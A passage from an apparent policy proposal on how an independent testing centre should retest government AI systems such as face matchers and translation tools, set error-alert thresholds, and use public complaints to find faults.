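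Someone wrongly detained has a much better case, and federal law allows claims against the government for some false arrests. A centre's public summary could help by showing how often the software is wrong. The government may be able to keep the full report out of court as a state secret, which is another reason to put error rates in the summary.

In late 2026, therefore, a centre could not count on any one of these bodies to make an unwilling agency act. It should send its reports to several of them at once, and the statute should make limits and bars take effect without further approval. Congress can also refuse to fund a system that has failed, if its committees have the report before they vote on the budget.

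### When to test again

The centre should run a short test on each new version before the agency installs it. It can run its fixed items on the old and new versions, compare the results item by item, and order a full test only if the results have changed. The agency could install an urgent security patch at once and have the centre run the short test within a week. If the checks for silent updates to a cloud-based service raise an alarm, the centre should respond as it would to an announced new version.

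A new use needs a full test even if the software hasn't changed. The agency should have to apply again when officers move a matcher from airports to the street, when an alert starts to justify detention instead of a second look, or when another agency gets access.

When the population being screened changes, the centre may be able to recalculate error rates without running new trials. Suppose an airport opens routes that raise one group's share of travellers from 2% to 15%, and the matcher wrongly flags 1% of that group but 0.1% of everyone else. The overall false positive rate doubles, from about 0.12% to 0.24%, although the software has not changed. If the centre has already measured the error rate for that group well, it can calculate the increase and tell the agency to expect twice as many false alerts. If it tested too few people from the group, it needs to recruit more.

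The agency and the centre should agree in advance on how many errors will trigger action. A matcher with a false positive rate of 0.1% that checks 10,000 travellers a day will raise about 10 false alerts. If the alerts are independent, 20 or more will occur by chance on only about one day in 290. One such day could prompt a check of the cameras and settings, and a second within a month could prompt a retest. A single grave error, such as the arrest of the wrong person, should prompt an investigation even if the day's total is normal.

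Retesting at fixed intervals catches changes that nobody noticed, such as an ageing set of watchlist photographs or new slang. Two years is reasonable for installed software and one year for a cloud-based service, though no experiment supports those exact figures. DHS and the FBI have reported 60 high-impact uses. If each test takes three months of one specialist's time, testing them all every two years would occupy seven or eight people full time (60 × 3 ÷ 24 = 7.5), about twice the number that the NSCAI's $1.2 million might pay for. An approval should not lapse just because the centre is behind, so the statute could allow one 90-day extension when the delay is the centre's fault.

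### Learning from complaints

People can complain about a system only if they know it was involved. After a stop, an officer could hand over a card with a case number and an address for complaints. The card need not reveal whether the person was on a watchlist. DHS already runs a redress programme for travellers who have repeated trouble at airports and borders. It gives them a number to use when booking flights, which helps airlines and screeners tell them apart from people with similar names. A case number for an AI alert would extend this kind of redress to the software's mistakes.

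The agency should send the centre a copy of each complaint that may involve a tested system, with the complainant's name removed unless they agree to share it. Anyone should be able to complain, including people who are not US persons, because the same faults will probably affect US persons too. With the complainant's consent, testers can rerun the photograph and find out whether the software, the camera, the watchlist entry or the officer was at fault.

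Complaints are a poor measure of how often a system fails. A citizen with a lawyer is more likely to complain than someone who fears deportation, and a group that never complains may be the worst affected. Complaints are more useful for suggesting what to test. If 12 of 40 complaints come from people with a sibling on the watchlist, the centre can recruit a few hundred pairs of siblings and measure how often the software confuses them. It should also keep the complainants' cases, with their permission, and run them on every new version to check that old faults have not returned. It should leave those cases out of the overall error rate, because it chose them for having gone wrong.

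The person should hear what the agency corrected, even if it cannot explain how the error happened. If the agency intercepted someone's calls, it usually cannot tell them even that, and that person will not complain. The centre could partly make up for the missing complaints by asking cleared linguists to recheck a random sample of translations from investigations that the agency closed without finding anything. Mistranslated calls should be more common in those cases than in others, and the centre can add the mistakes to the next test.
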